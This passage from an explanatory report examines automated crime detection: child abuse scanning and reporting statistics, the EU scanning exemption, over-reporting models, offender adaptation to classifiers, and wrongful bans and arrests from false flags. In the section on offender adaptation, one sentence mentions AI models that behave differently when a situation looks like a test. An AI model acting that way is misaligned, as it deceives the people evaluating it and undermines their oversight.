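The BKA found that 99,375 of the 2024 tips (48%) were not criminally relevant. Some may be the software's mistakes, while others may involve pictures that are legal in Germany. The person pictured may be an adult who looks young, or someone whose age nobody can establish. The total doesn't separate these cases, so nobody can calculate a software error rate from it. To make that possible, the BKA would have to record why it rejected each tip.

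The law can also change while the software stays the same. In 2021 Germany toughened its law on abuse images so much that forwarding a picture from a chat to warn a teacher could be a serious crime. Parliament corrected this in 2024, although possession in such cases can still be punished. A hash match on the picture would have been equally accurate under both versions of the law.

A criminally relevant tip can lead to a child or teenager rather than a dangerous adult. About 40% of German suspects in cases of child and youth pornography are children or teenagers, according to the federal crime report that heise online describes. Holger Münch, the BKA's president, said that some had filmed themselves and shared the footage out of curiosity or under pressure from friends. BMI, BKA and UBSKM add that many of those who share such material don't realise they may be committing an offence. A report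 about a 15-year-old who sent a picture of herself correctly identifies an illegal image, but she isn't the kind of offender most people who support scanning have in mind.

The police also can't always identify a suspect from a relevant tip. According to Münch, they do so for about 75% of leads. They drop the rest because the evidence has gone, so a dropped lead does not show whether the flag was right. Münch expects the police to identify a suspect for 95% of leads if internet providers have to keep records of their customers' IP addresses for three months. In the worst cases, an innocent person ends up under suspicion.

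### How many children do the reports help to find?

The Commission's strongest argument is that EU countries identified 22,473 child victims in 2024. It concludes that voluntary reporting "appears to make a significant contribution" to protecting many children.

Germany accounts for 19,344 of those children, or 86%. The German figure covers all victims police identified, including those in cases unrelated to the internet. The other countries identified 3,129, and some of their figures also mix online and offline cases or include children police learned of in other ways. The Commission acknowledges these problems and says it cannot calculate how many children were identified because of companies' reports.

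A few countries come closer to counting only those children. Austria received 18,276 NCMEC reports in 2024 and identified six children on the basis of such reports. Denmark received 10,918 and identified 105 children, not counting those found by other means. That is about one child for every 3,000 reports in Austria and one for every 100 in Denmark. Largely the same companies send reports to both countries, so the thirtyfold difference is more likely to come from how the police investigate and keep records than from the quality of the reports.

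Convictions are no easier to trace, because only Estonia and Sweden confirmed that their figures were limited to convictions resulting from NCMEC reports. Estonia had 13 convictions in 2023 and four in 2024, and NCMEC sent it more than 4,000 reports in each of those years. Sweden had 95 convictions in 2023 and 14 in 2024. Trials take time, so the most recent numbers will probably rise, and convictions often result from reports made in earlier years.

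The reports are still useful. According to the Bundestag document, a considerable share of the crimes that German police solve in this area already depends on them. Even when no arrest follows, reports can also help victims, including those whose abuse has been circulating for 20 years, by getting the material taken down. NCMEC sent online services more than 172,000 notices about images and text in 2025, and images and videos took an average of 2.6 days to come down.

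The Commission also had to judge whether scanning everyone's messages is proportionate, meaning that the benefit justifies the intrusion. It found the data insufficient for a definitive answer, but concluded that there are "no indications" that the scanning is disproportionate. With data this poor, there would be few such indications even if it were. The Commission argues that it would be wrong to require a minimum number of rescued children, given what abuse does to a child. That is fair, but judging the benefit still requires knowing how many of these children the police would have found without the scanning.

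### The crying wolf model

Economists have studied over-reporting most closely in banking. Banks must report transactions they suspect involve money laundering, and regulators fine banks that don't. Előd Takáts showed in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) that raising the fines can leave investigators worse informed.

In Takáts's model, a bank monitors transactions and privately estimates how suspicious each one is, but it can never be certain. It reports some transactions to the government, which sees the reports but not the bank's estimates. If the bank doesn't report a transaction that turns out to be laundering, it pays a fine.

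Suppose a report costs the bank €100 in staff time. The bank will report a transaction if the fine it expects to pay for staying silent is larger than that. With a fine of €1,000 for each missed case, silence about a transaction with a 5% chance of being laundering costs the bank €50 on average, so it doesn't report. With a fine of €10,000, silence costs €500, so it does. In general, the bank reports whenever

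probability of laundering > cost of a report / fine for a missed case

In this example, the bank now has 100 transactions that each have a 50% chance of being laundering, 1,000 with a 5% chance and 20,000 with a 0.2% chance. The police can investigate 500 reports. If they receive more, they pick at random because they can't tell the reports apart.

| Fine for a missed case | Bank reports anything above | Reports | Real cases among them | Precision | Real cases the police find |
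|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €1,000 | 10% | 100 | 50 | 50% | 50 |
| €10,000 | 1% | 1,100 | 100 | 9% | about 45 |
| €100,000 | 0.1% | 21,100 | 140 | 0.7% | about 3 |

With the highest fine, banks report the most real cases, but the police find the fewest. A bank that reports every transaction helps the police no more than one that reports none, because either way the police learn nothing about where to look.

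Abolishing the fines would not work either, because the bank would then have no reason to monitor anything. Takáts suggests lowering excessive fines and charging banks a fee for each report. In the example, a fee of €900 would bring the cost of a report to €1,000. Even with a fine of €10,000, the bank would then report only transactions with a risk above 10% and would still have a strong reason to look for them.

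The argument relies heavily on the assumption that the police cannot see how suspicious the bank was. If the bank honestly scored its suspicion in each report, the police could start with the 100 most suspicious and find 50 real cases, however many weak reports the bank also sent. A bank that fears fines may not want to put in writing that it found a customer only slightly suspicious, but a clearing house can do some of the ranking itself, as NCMEC does when it escalates one report in 400.

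The model also fits some kinds of child abuse report better than others. A hash match with a verified image leaves little doubt, so higher fines can't dilute these reports much. Companies are far less certain about grooming, trafficking and images that nobody has reviewed before. The REPORT Act extended the duty to report to grooming and trafficking, so any dilution should appear there first.

The police figures are mixed. In Denmark, reports rose every year while cases fell. This looks like crying wolf, but a shortage of officers would produce the same pattern. In Germany, tips rose by about 25,400 between 2023 and 2024, and relevant tips rose by about 17,000. If the quality of the other tips stayed the same, about two thirds of the additional tips were relevant, a higher share than before. Both series end in 2024, so they include only a few months of the REPORT Act.

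Few politicians would want to charge companies a fee for reporting child abuse. NCMEC takes the milder step of notifying companies whose reports consistently lack substance and publishing the names of the worst. It says reports from Amazon AI Services, Grindr and X.AI improved significantly in the first months of 2026. AI companies that refer users to the police face the same choice between not reporting and over-reporting.

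### What becomes of bank alerts

Takáts found that American experience fit the model. Fines grew, particularly after the Patriot Act of 2001, and banks sent more and more reports, yet prosecutions for money laundering fell. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because American investigators also moved to counter-terrorism work in those years, which could also explain the fall.

The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 institutions for its 2018 report *Getting to Effectiveness*. In a year, their staff reviewed about 16 million alerts from monitoring software and filed some 640,000 reports of suspicious activity, or one for every 25 alerts. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up with the bank on about 4% of the reports. If that rate applied to all the reports, law enforcement would have followed up on roughly one alert in 600.

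The survey probably understates how useful the reports are, and the banks that paid for the work behind the reports would like lighter rules. American investigators can search a database of these reports without telling the bank, so a report can help a case even if they never contact the bank. When a bank decides not to report an alert, an employee has looked at the payments and found an acceptable explanation. The customer may still be guilty, because a competent money launderer will have prepared such an explanation.

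Europol, the EU's police agency, found in *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) that European authorities investigated only about 10% of suspicious transaction reports further, a share that had not changed since 2006. Britain and the Netherlands received more than 65% of all the reports. Dutch firms have to report "unusual" transactions, including some that simply exceed a set amount, so the Dutch total includes many that nobody considered suspicious. As with the German tips, the reports that went no further are a mixture of cases involving innocent customers, cases that lacked evidence and cases that nobody had time to investigate.

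Both studies are several years old, and banks have since bought newer software. But banks and police can't tell whether that software is more precise unless investigators report back to the banks on which reports were right. Without that feedback, a bank has to train its software on its own employees' decisions, much as researchers trained trafficking classifiers on annotators' opinions.

### The EU's scanning law

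EU law regulates scanning as well as reporting. Since December 2020, the ePrivacy Directive, which protects the confidentiality of communications, has covered webmail and messaging services. Companies therefore need an exemption to scan private messages for child abuse. The EU passed a temporary exemption in 2021 and later extended it to 3 April 2026 while it negotiated a permanent law, which the Commission had proposed in 2022.

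The next extension failed at first. In March 2026, members of the European Parliament wanted to limit scanning to material already identified or flagged, and to users whom a judicial authority reasonably suspected, according to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online*. They could not agree on this with the national governments. The European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* records that Parliament voted down the extension on 26 March by 311 votes to 228. The exemption lapsed on 3 April.

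The law came back in July after Parliament failed to reject it. The national governments, which meet in the Council of the EU, had adopted their own version, and Parliament needed an absolute majority of 360 members to reject that version, the Cyprus News Agency reported. On 9 July, 314 members voted to reject it and 276 voted against rejection, so the opponents had more votes but were 46 short of the number they needed. Parliament did amend the text to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages, and the Council accepted this on 23 July. The law took effect on 31 July, according to Digital Policy Alert, and runs until 3 April 2028.

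Scanning remains voluntary. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) sets the conditions for companies that choose to do it:

- They may not scan audio, or any message to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied".
- A person must confirm suspected new images and suspected grooming before the company reports them. Matches with known images don't need this check.
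- Software that scans text may look only for patterns that point to abuse, and must not be able to work out what the conversation is about.
- Users whose content or account the company blocks must learn how to complain to the company or a supervisory authority, and that they can go to court.
- Companies must publish the number and ratio of their false positives, on a standard form.

The requirement for human confirmation partly addresses over-reporting, because it stops companies from forwarding what a classifier flags without reading it. It will help less if reviewers are as afraid of missing a case as the company is. The first error figures under the new law are due at the end of January 2027.

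Supporters of scanning argue mainly that the police would not learn of many crimes without it. Europol's director, Catherine De Bolle, expressed grave concerns about investigations when the exemption was about to expire, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*. B.T.'s *EU forlænger ordning med scanning af beskeder for overgrebsmateriale* (2026) mentions a joint letter in which children's organisations called the withdrawal of the scheme "irresponsible". The Commission points out that reports of grooming have risen twelvefold in three years and reports of newly created abuse material more than 200-fold, according to CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*. These figures count reports, so they have all the problems described above.

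Some of the supporters' numbers are wrong. The EPP Group, the centre-right party group in the European Parliament, said the lapse had caused Europe to miss up to 55,000 reports of child abuse a day. That is close to NCMEC's daily total for the whole world. Reports concerning the EU came to about 2,600 a day in 2024, and more than half of them did not come from chat, messaging or email services.

Opponents object that companies search everyone's messages, including those of millions of people whom nobody suspects. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament and the best-known critic of the scheme, told the news agency AFP that mass surveillance by big technology companies offers false security, and that targeted police work protects children better. Euronews (2025) reported that when the Council agreed its position on the permanent law in November 2025, he called the voluntary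 scanning in it "error-prone". The term fits grooming classifiers much better than hash matching.

Searching only suspects, as Parliament proposed in March, would raise the base rate and so produce fewer false positives. But it would miss every offender the police do not already suspect, and companies' reports are one of the main ways the police find suspects. Restricting the software to known images would remove the least reliable tools, but it would mostly find past abuse and miss new images and grooming conversations, which may be the only sign that a child is in danger now.

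Neither side was fully satisfied with the exclusion of encrypted messages. France voted for the law so that reports could resume, but said in a statement attached to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026) that the wording was "very broad". The phrase "will be applied" appears to rule out even scanning a picture on the sender's phone before the app encrypts it. As more services adopt encryption, the law will cover a shrinking share of private messages, however good the software is.

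For almost four months, companies had no EU exemption for scanning private messages. This lapse could provide better evidence than either side has offered so far. If countries recorded which investigations began with a company's report, and which companies stopped scanning, researchers could compare the number of children identified from those months with the months before and after. They would have to allow for the time between a report and an identification, which in Sweden has been as long as five years.

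## How do offenders adapt, and who is flagged instead?

Offenders who learn which signs a system looks for have a strong reason to avoid showing them. Innocent people carry on as before, because they don't know which signs matter and have no reason to find out. A detector can therefore get worse even if its software stays the same.

Suppose that in the city of a million people with 100 offenders, half of the offenders the software used to catch learn to avoid it. The police then lower the threshold until the software catches 90 offenders again, which in this example triples the false positive rate.

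| | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Offenders flagged | Innocent people flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before offenders adapt | 90% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.89% |
| After they adapt | 45% | 1% | 45 | 9,999 | 0.45% |
| After police lower the threshold | 90% | 3% | 90 | 29,997 | 0.30% |

At first, officers have to check about 112 people to find one offender. That rises to 223 after the offenders adapt, and to 334 after the threshold changes. Precision halves in the second row because nearly all the flags were already wrong. A more precise system loses a smaller share of its precision. On the website where 90 of 190 flagged adverts involved trafficking, losing half of the correct flags would lower precision from 47% to 31%.

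The police may not notice the change, since the total number of flags falls by less than half a percent. Tests on old cases don't reveal it either, because the offenders in them had not yet adapted. AI developers have a similar problem with models that behave differently when a situation looks like a test. Retraining on recent arrests may not help much, because the offenders police still catch are the ones who didn't adapt.

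### Strategic classification

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, modelled this problem as a game between two players. The first, called Jury, publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. The second, called Contestant, sees the rule and can change their own features before Jury applies it, but changes cost something. Write f(y) for Jury's decision about someone with features y, which is 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, and c(x, y) for the cost of changing from x to y. Contestant starts at x and picks the y that maximises

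f(y) − c(x, y)

Contestant gains 2 by being accepted instead of rejected, so they make a change whenever the cheapest one that secures acceptance costs less than 2. But Jury wants to classify Contestant correctly as they were before the change. For example, students whose parents own many books tend to do better at school. If a school used this to choose students, parents could buy books that nobody reads.

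When offenders adapt to avoid being flagged, the best response is often a stricter rule. Suppose a website gives every advert a suspicion score and flags those that score 50 or more. Lowering a score by one point costs the advertiser $100 in lost business, and avoiding a flag is worth $1,000 to them. Traffickers whose adverts score in the 50s change the wording and escape. The website can stop them by flagging every advert that scores 40 or more, because getting an advert from 50 to below 40 costs more than $1,000. But a sex worker whose advert scores 45, and who was not flagged under the old rule, must now give up about $500 of business or accept a flag.

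In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) call this kind of cost the "social burden", which they define as the average cost that people who deserve a favourable decision must incur to get one. For a broad class of cost functions, they prove that any rule that is more accurate than the ordinary one when people game it also increases the burden. The burden can also fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups, and the gap widens as accuracy improves. Their main example is credit scoring, where even creditworthy Americans open extra credit lines just to raise their scores.

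Credit applicants at least know that a score exists, but most innocent people screened by crime-detection software do not know the rule, so they are falsely flagged even when a small change would have prevented it. Keeping the rule secret makes this worse and may only briefly keep offenders from learning it. Hardt and colleagues point out that information about a classifier can leak and that outsiders can often work out the classifier from its decisions, although they accept that some classifiers may need secrecy to work well.

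*Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) describes a method that accounts for expected gaming when training a classifier. On spam data from a Brazilian social network, the method beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming, but its overall accuracy still declined as gaming increased.

Some signs last longer because offenders can't drop them without defeating their own purpose. A spammer trying to spread malicious software through a link has to include the link. Someone who wants to share a known abuse image has to send the image, which is one reason hash matching still works after so many years of public use. But a lasting sign is useful only if innocent people don't show it too. Traffickers who advertise sex need to give customers a way to make contact, but so does everyone else who sells sex through adverts,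 so including one isn't evidence of coercion.

### How long can the phone number sign last?

The strongest sign of trafficking in Lugo-Graulich's study was an obscured phone number, which was probably an attempt to avoid detection by software. The researchers put their guide for investigators on a public website, where traffickers can read it too. If half of the traffickers who obscure their numbers stopped, the sign's likelihood ratio would fall from 5.5 to 2.8. At a base rate of 1%, its precision would fall from about 5% to under 3%. If the share of innocent advertisers who obscure their numbers also doubled, perhaps because they feared the police, the ratio would fall to 1.4, and the sign would barely help to distinguish traffickers from innocent advertisers.

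Disguised numbers may remain a useful sign of trafficking for longer than this suggests, because a trafficker who goes back to a plain number makes it easy for software to collect the number and link the adverts. Police would then lose the disguise as a clue, but they could follow the links between adverts. Traffickers would no longer have this reason to disguise their numbers if they found another way to keep the adverts from being linked, or if software learned to read the disguised numbers.

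Lugo-Graulich cites earlier research showing that advertising habits change quickly, so investigators have to keep revising what they look for. Her own data came from closed cases, so they describe past habits. She suggests repeating the study periodically.

### What happened after Backpage closed

Websites can also remove signs of trafficking from adverts. *Can Platform Accountability Reduce Sex Trafficking?*, a preliminary draft by Zeng, Chen and colleagues, reports that a US Senate investigation found Backpage had deleted words such as "teenage" and "amber alert" from adverts before publishing them. Software that searched for those words would have missed these adverts.

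Backpage had itself grown because of an earlier closure. *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how Craigslist removed its adult section in 2010 under pressure from 17 state attorneys general. Buyers and sellers moved to Backpage, which became the market leader.

In March 2018 Congress passed two bills, FOSTA and SESTA, to make websites liable if they knowingly assisted, facilitated or supported sex trafficking. Craigslist closed its personals section two days later. The Justice Department seized Backpage on 6 April, and FOSTA became law on 11 April. GAO says these events came so close together that nobody can attribute later changes to the seizure or the law alone.

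The number of online sex adverts fell sharply after Backpage was shut down, then recovered. By the autumn of 2018, leading escort sites carried about 146,000 new adverts a day in the United States, according to Marinus Analytics figures in infonews.ca's *Online sex ads rebound, months after shutdown of Backpage*.

In *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns*, Zeng, Smith and Danaher (2022) tested whether the closures caused this growth on other sites. They compared 153 American cities, some of which had relied on Backpage and Craigslist far more than others. Adverts on other sites grew most in the cities that had lost the most adverts, as would be expected if the closures were responsible. By the seventh month, each advert removed from the two sites had led to an average of 0.73 new ones elsewhere. More than three quarters of the increase went to sites outside the United States, and some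 American sites moved their registration abroad.

The same comparison showed no statistically significant effect on recorded trafficking cases, prostitution arrests, rapes or murders of women. The trafficking result is imprecise, although the researchers call these results precise. Their best estimate is a 2.5% fall in cases, but the published standard error is compatible with anything from a fall of about a quarter to a rise of about 40%. They also counted only discovered cases, so the count could have stayed the same if trafficking had increased while investigators became worse at finding it.

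There is some evidence that investigators did become worse at finding trafficking. According to GAO, a 2019 FBI document says that the agency's ability to identify and locate victims and traffickers had decreased significantly since the seizure of Backpage. Officers had known Backpage well, and the company generally answered legal requests for information, whereas getting evidence from a foreign site can take months or years. In the study that the National Institute of Justice funded, investigators said that few of the remaining sites cooperated with subpoenas and that prosecutions had fallen as a result. However, by the Senate's account, Backpage had also deleted words that would have shown officers which adverts to ask about.

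By March 2021, prosecutors had brought only one case under the new law's provision for aggravated offences. They told GAO that they had succeeded with racketeering and money-laundering charges instead.

The move also made flags less precise, because some sellers went to social media, dating apps and messaging services, where most people are doing something unrelated. If 1% of escort adverts involved trafficking, about 5% of the flags from Tong and colleagues' classifier for those adverts would be correct. On a dating app where one profile in 10,000 involved trafficking, about 0.05% would be correct, even if the classifier worked equally well there. FBI officials told GAO that information about trafficking is hard to separate out on these services because they have a legitimate purpose.

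Advertising sites also became harder to search after Backpage closed. They carried more spam and scams, possibly because their owners could not attract or afford staff to screen adverts. A fake advert can contain every supposed sign of trafficking, and an officer who follows it up finds nobody.

People who sold sex by choice had to adapt too, although they were not the law's target. A dominatrix in Lugo-Graulich's focus groups said her new site charged almost double what Backpage had and reached half as many potential clients. Reason's *Deplatforming Doesn't Make Sex Work Safer* reports a survey by the sex workers' rights group COYOTE RI, in which 11% of participants who had never worked on the street began to do so after FOSTA. The share was 17% among trafficking survivors, whom the law was meant to protect. An advocacy group's survey can't show how common this was nationally, but Brookings,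 a think tank, also concludes from several studies that the law probably put sex workers at greater risk.

### When fewer flags do not mean less crime

Offenders can also escape detection without changing their behaviour if the service they use adopts encryption. This probably explains part of the two-thirds drop in reports about EU users of chat, messaging and email services between 2022 and 2024. According to the European Commission, EU reports from social media and gaming platforms rose by 21% over the same period, and reports of grooming also kept rising. Anyone judging by the messaging reports alone would conclude that abuse had collapsed.

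Encryption lowers precision, the share of flags that are correct, only if offenders adopt it at a higher rate than innocent people. If half of each group moved to a service that nobody scans, correct and false flags would both halve, so precision would stay the same. If 80% of offenders moved and 50% of everyone else did, the odds that a flag was correct would fall by 60%.

Microsoft's figures are weak evidence that offenders haven't been leaving its services faster than other users. If they had, the share of scanned items that Microsoft identified as abuse material should have fallen, but it was the same in 2023 and 2024. However, the figures cover only one company over two years, and they don't count offenders who had left earlier.

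### What avoiding detection costs offenders

Many offenders don't adapt. Companies have long said publicly that they scan for abuse items, yet Microsoft still finds tens of thousands a year. Some offenders may not know about the scanning, and others may be careless. A system therefore still catches these offenders even if more careful ones can avoid it.

Offenders who do adapt can't hide completely, because sellers need buyers to find them. Justice Department officials told GAO that most adverts for commercial sex remain on the ordinary web rather than the dark web, which requires special software. Sites have to connect buyers and sellers in the same area, and some of their users lack the skill to reach more hidden sites.

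Sellers who move to a new site can also lose customers. The US Helsinki Commission (CSCE), an American government body, quotes the head of the anti-trafficking group Polaris as saying that the market had gone from "centralized and crowded to dispersed and sparse". Reuters' *Report gives glimpse into murky world of U.S. prostitution in post-Backpage era* quotes Rob Spectre, whose company Childsafe.AI monitors the trade, as saying that "the ads are back but the buyers aren't". Buyers complained on review sites about higher prices and trouble finding genuine sellers. The number of adverts may therefore overstate how far the market had recovered.

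Zeng, Chen and colleagues studied prices to see whether the law affected the sale of children. After it passed, prices for the youngest group on a review site rose by 7% to 17% relative to those for older people. They infer that minors had become harder to sell, so fewer were available. This is the best evidence that the law achieved its main purpose, but it is indirect. The site had no category for anyone under 18, so the youngest group consisted mostly or entirely of people listed as 18 to 24. That group also accounted for only about 400 of the 4,730 prices in the main analysis. Prices could also have risen because young adults demanded more money for riskier work.

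Some campaigners take these drawbacks as a sign that the authorities closed too few sites. *The Challenges of Illicit Ad Sites* (2022) argues that more closures would greatly disrupt the main way traffickers and buyers communicate. Research on other illegal markets partly supports this. Zeng, Smith and Danaher cite studies in which closing one or two large drug markets or piracy sites mostly moved the trade elsewhere, while action against many sites or suppliers reduced it. They suggest that internet providers could block many sites at once, including foreign ones, but say the available evidence can't show whether this would work against trafficking. Blocking the sites would also cut off everyone who advertises on them by choice, without anyone having to decide whether any particular advert involved trafficking.

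## Who is harmed by false flags, and how?

Most people a system wrongly flags never find out. An employee looks at the flagged photograph or payment, sees nothing wrong and closes the case, and the only harm is that a stranger has looked at something private. The harm becomes serious when a company closes the person's account, or the police arrest them, before anyone has established what happened.

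Journalists and lawyers have documented some of these cases in detail. They hear mainly from people who complained, so their cases show how a false flag can harm someone but not how often that happens. Few organisations have counted the people they wrongly accused.

### Photographs for the doctor

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco noticed that his toddler's penis was swollen. A nurse asked the parents to send photographs for a doctor to look at before a video appointment. Kashmir Hill of the New York Times told the father's story in *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022), where she calls him Mark.

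Mark's phone backed the pictures up to Google, whose software flagged them, and two days later Google disabled his account. He lost his email, contacts and years of family photographs. He also lost his phone number, because Google was his mobile operator. The company reported him, and the San Francisco police obtained a warrant for the contents of his account. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred but had trouble reaching Mark, whose phone number and email address no longer worked.

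Hill found a second father, in Texas, who had photographed his son for a doctor. The police cleared him too. *From 2022, on Google's Account Locking Practices* reports that both men fought Google's decision without success and that Google stood by it.

These were screening errors, because there was no crime. The software correctly detected a child's genitals in the pictures, but it had no information about why they were taken. A Google reviewer who sees only the photograph cannot know that a nurse asked for it. Google counts a flag as wrong only if its own reviewers reject it, so an error rate calculated this way would not include a case like Mark's.

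### Banned for child exploitation

Instagram and Facebook users have described similar experiences, usually without learning what triggered them. More than 500 people contacted the BBC in 2025 to say that Meta, which owns both services, had wrongly banned them. In BBC News' *Angry, confused and worried about police*, a 21-year-old woman in Texas who hopes to become a lawyer working with children says Meta suspended her for just over two weeks for breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. Meta never told her which post led to the suspension, but she wondered whether it was a picture of herself and a friend, also 21, in bikini tops. Meta restored her account about seven hours after the BBC raised the case.

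A former teacher in London, whom the BBC calls Ryan, lost his account in May under the same rules. He spent a month appealing, and the BBC understands that a human moderator then looked at the case and confirmed the ban. At the end of July Instagram apologised and said he had done nothing wrong. Hours after the BBC asked Meta about him, the company banned him again, this time from Facebook as well.

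Instagram's apology is good evidence that Ryan's first ban was a mistake. The Texan woman's case is less clear, because she got no explanation and the company may have reversed its decision after a journalist called only to avoid bad publicity. Meta also accused some of the 500 people of other things. Duncan Edmonstone, who has stage four lung cancer, lost access to his patient support groups for 12 days over the company's cybersecurity rules.

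No one outside Meta can calculate an error rate from these complaints. Meta said in July 2025 that it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and imagery relating to children. If 1% of those removals were wrong, the errors would have affected about 6,350 people, but the true share could be much higher or lower.

*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on a New York Times investigation, describes the case of Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years. Hackers took control of her accounts, and Meta then deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. If the hackers posted illegal images, the software may have identified the images correctly, but Meta held the wrong person responsible. Rodney sent identity documents and complained to a federal regulator, but made no progress until the newspaper intervened.

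A Meta spokesman told the Times that the company's new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its staff and catch 10% more violations, and that older tools had banned the five accounts the newspaper asked about. The 13% figure is hard to interpret without the number of mistakes. If it is per decision and the new tools make 20% more decisions than the staff did, the number of wrongful decisions would rise by about 4%.

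People in these cases lost income, photographs and contacts, and suffered distress. Ryan also worried that police officers would "knock on the door", but nobody in the BBC's story describes a visit. Many more users are unhappy about losing accounts for various reasons. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation, received over 750 public comments on its first case about a permanent ban, according to its *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case*. The board found that ban justified.

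### Arrested for somebody else's crime

In August 2024 police in Florida arrested Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber, for trying to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. The crime may well have happened, but Dillon lived more than 300 miles away and said he had never been to the town. He was misidentified after a crime was reported, and nobody had been screening his behaviour.

The ACLU represents Dillon, and its *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) describes what led to his arrest. An employee of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran grainy surveillance pictures through facial recognition software, which returned Dillon as a possible match. Police put his photograph in a line-up, a restaurant worker picked it, and a court issued an arrest warrant. According to the ACLU, the police did not tell the court that a restaurant employee had described the suspect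 as a "regular", or that a search of licence plate readers had found no trace of Dillon's car near the restaurant around that time.

According to Dillon's lawsuit, the software rated the two faces "a 93% match" (ABC News, *Man sues law enforcement*, 2026). That score measures how similar the software rated the two pictures, not the chance that Dillon was the suspect, though an officer could easily confuse the two. A large database contains many lookalikes. If it holds ten million faces, and one innocent person in a million resembles the suspect closely enough to come up, a search will return about ten innocent people. If the offender's photograph is not in the database, everyone the search returns is innocent.

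The line-up added less evidence than it seemed to. ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) argues that the false match tainted it, because the software had chosen Dillon for his resemblance to the suspect. The witness in effect repeated the software's mistake. For example, if witnesses normally picked the real offender 60% of the time and an innocent suspect 10% of the time, a pick would have a likelihood ratio of 6. If they picked an innocent lookalike 40% of the time, the ratio would fall to 1.5.

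Dillon spent a night in jail, then borrowed money and pledged the title to his truck to post bond. He also lost income, and his mugshot is still online. Prosecutors dropped the case. ABC News reports that they did so within weeks, while the ACLU refers to months of prosecution. Clearing the arrest from his record took nearly a year.

The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the facial recognition system, told ABC News that its results are "never 'matches'" and that officers must investigate independently before making an arrest. It blames the officer who relied on the result. That fairly describes where the process failed, although the office still supplied the lead to a force that used it badly.

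A second Florida case came to light in September 2026. Jacksonville deputies running a child-sex sting arrested a 38-year-old father of two, known publicly as Nick, on charges that included soliciting a child online. *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn't on list of unreliable cops* (Webster-Bass, 2026) reports that he had committed none of the crimes and that the lead officer had relied on facial recognition instead of investigating fully. The case cost him $45,000, according to *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026), and a court separated him from his daughter. A judge later ordered officials to expunge the case, but a police report that should have been erased remained.

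The officer's mistake left less of a record. Prosecutors keep a "Brady List" of police whose credibility as witnesses is in doubt, but a defence lawyer who checked it would not find this mistake. A spokesman told Webster-Bass that officers generally go on the list for dishonesty or an arrest, "not for mistakes".

The same technology can do as much harm when police investigate ordinary crimes. Jalil Richardson, from North Carolina, spent nearly three months in a Jacksonville jail over a car theft he had not committed, according to Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him*. The ACLU says a North Carolina man jailed for three months after a false match lost his job, his home and custody of his children.

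As of June 2026, the ACLU knew of 15 people in the United States whom police had wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match. This is a minimum, because a defendant who never learns that the police used the software cannot report it. We can't calculate an error rate from this count, because nobody has published the number of searches or the number of arrests that followed them.

### What sex workers stand to lose

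Adverts for sex are a poor guide to who is being trafficked, so most of the people police meet by acting on them will be false positives. In Canada, immigration rules bar temporary foreign workers from the sex industry. If police mistake a migrant who sells sex by choice for a trafficking victim, they may find grounds to deport her.

*Policing sex work online* (Brown, 2024) reviews earlier research, which found that raids on sex work premises rarely uncover trafficking victims and leave workers, especially migrants, with fewer safe places to work. Other studies linked closer policing of online platforms with lower incomes and worse conditions for workers. These harms come from policing in general, and none of this research isolates the effect of a software flag.

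The 21 people Brown interviewed mostly made predictions about the software. One sign of trafficking it looks for is more than one name in an advert. Eleven interviewees thought this was ordinary, and seven thought it could be suspicious if there were three or more names. Sex workers often advertise in pairs so that somebody can step in if a client becomes violent. If police treat a second name as a sign of trafficking, some workers may work alone, which is more dangerous. Nobody has measured whether this has happened.

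Some participants had already lost services for other reasons. Eight of them mentioned restrictions by PayPal, Visa and Mastercard on people in the sex industry. One woman said her phone company had cut off her service because she sent too many texts and videos, and that an employee then shamed her over an advert the company had found online. Another moved from webcam work to meeting clients in person after websites began requiring government identification.

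Most of these losses are not strictly false positives, because a payment company that refuses all sex workers has correctly identified its customer's job and decided that the whole trade is too risky. A more accurate trafficking detector would help these customers only if the company was willing to use it to keep some of them. Brown's sample can't show how common these losses are, because 21 volunteers do not represent the whole trade.

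### How heavier policing makes predictions worse

Brown's participants worried most about migrant, transgender and racialised sex workers, whom police already watch more closely. Pollanen argues mathematically that software can be expected to make more mistakes about such groups, even if their members offend no more often than anyone else. The argument concerns pretrial risk scores, many of which add up recorded warning signs such as earlier arrests and missed court dates.

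Suppose a tool flags anyone with at least three of five warning signs. In a lightly policed district, an innocent person has a 10% chance of having each sign on file and about a 0.9% chance of being flagged. In a heavily policed district, where officers stop and arrest people more often, the chance for each sign is 20%, and the chance of being flagged is about 5.8%. An innocent person there is almost seven times as likely to be flagged, even though each sign is only twice as likely to be on file.

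A longer list of signs widens the gap. If the tool flags anyone with at least six of ten signs, both false positive rates fall, but the rate in the heavily policed district is now about 43 times as high. Pollanen proves that the ratio grows exponentially with the number of signs, as long as the tool demands a fixed share of them:

(1/k) × log(q_B / q_A) → I_A(θ) − I_B(θ), which is greater than zero

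Here k is the number of signs, θ is the share of them needed for a flag, and q_A and q_B are the false positive rates in the lightly policed group (A) and the heavily policed group (B). I_A and I_B measure how quickly an innocent person's chance of reaching that share shrinks as k grows. That chance shrinks more slowly in group B because q_B is closer to θ.

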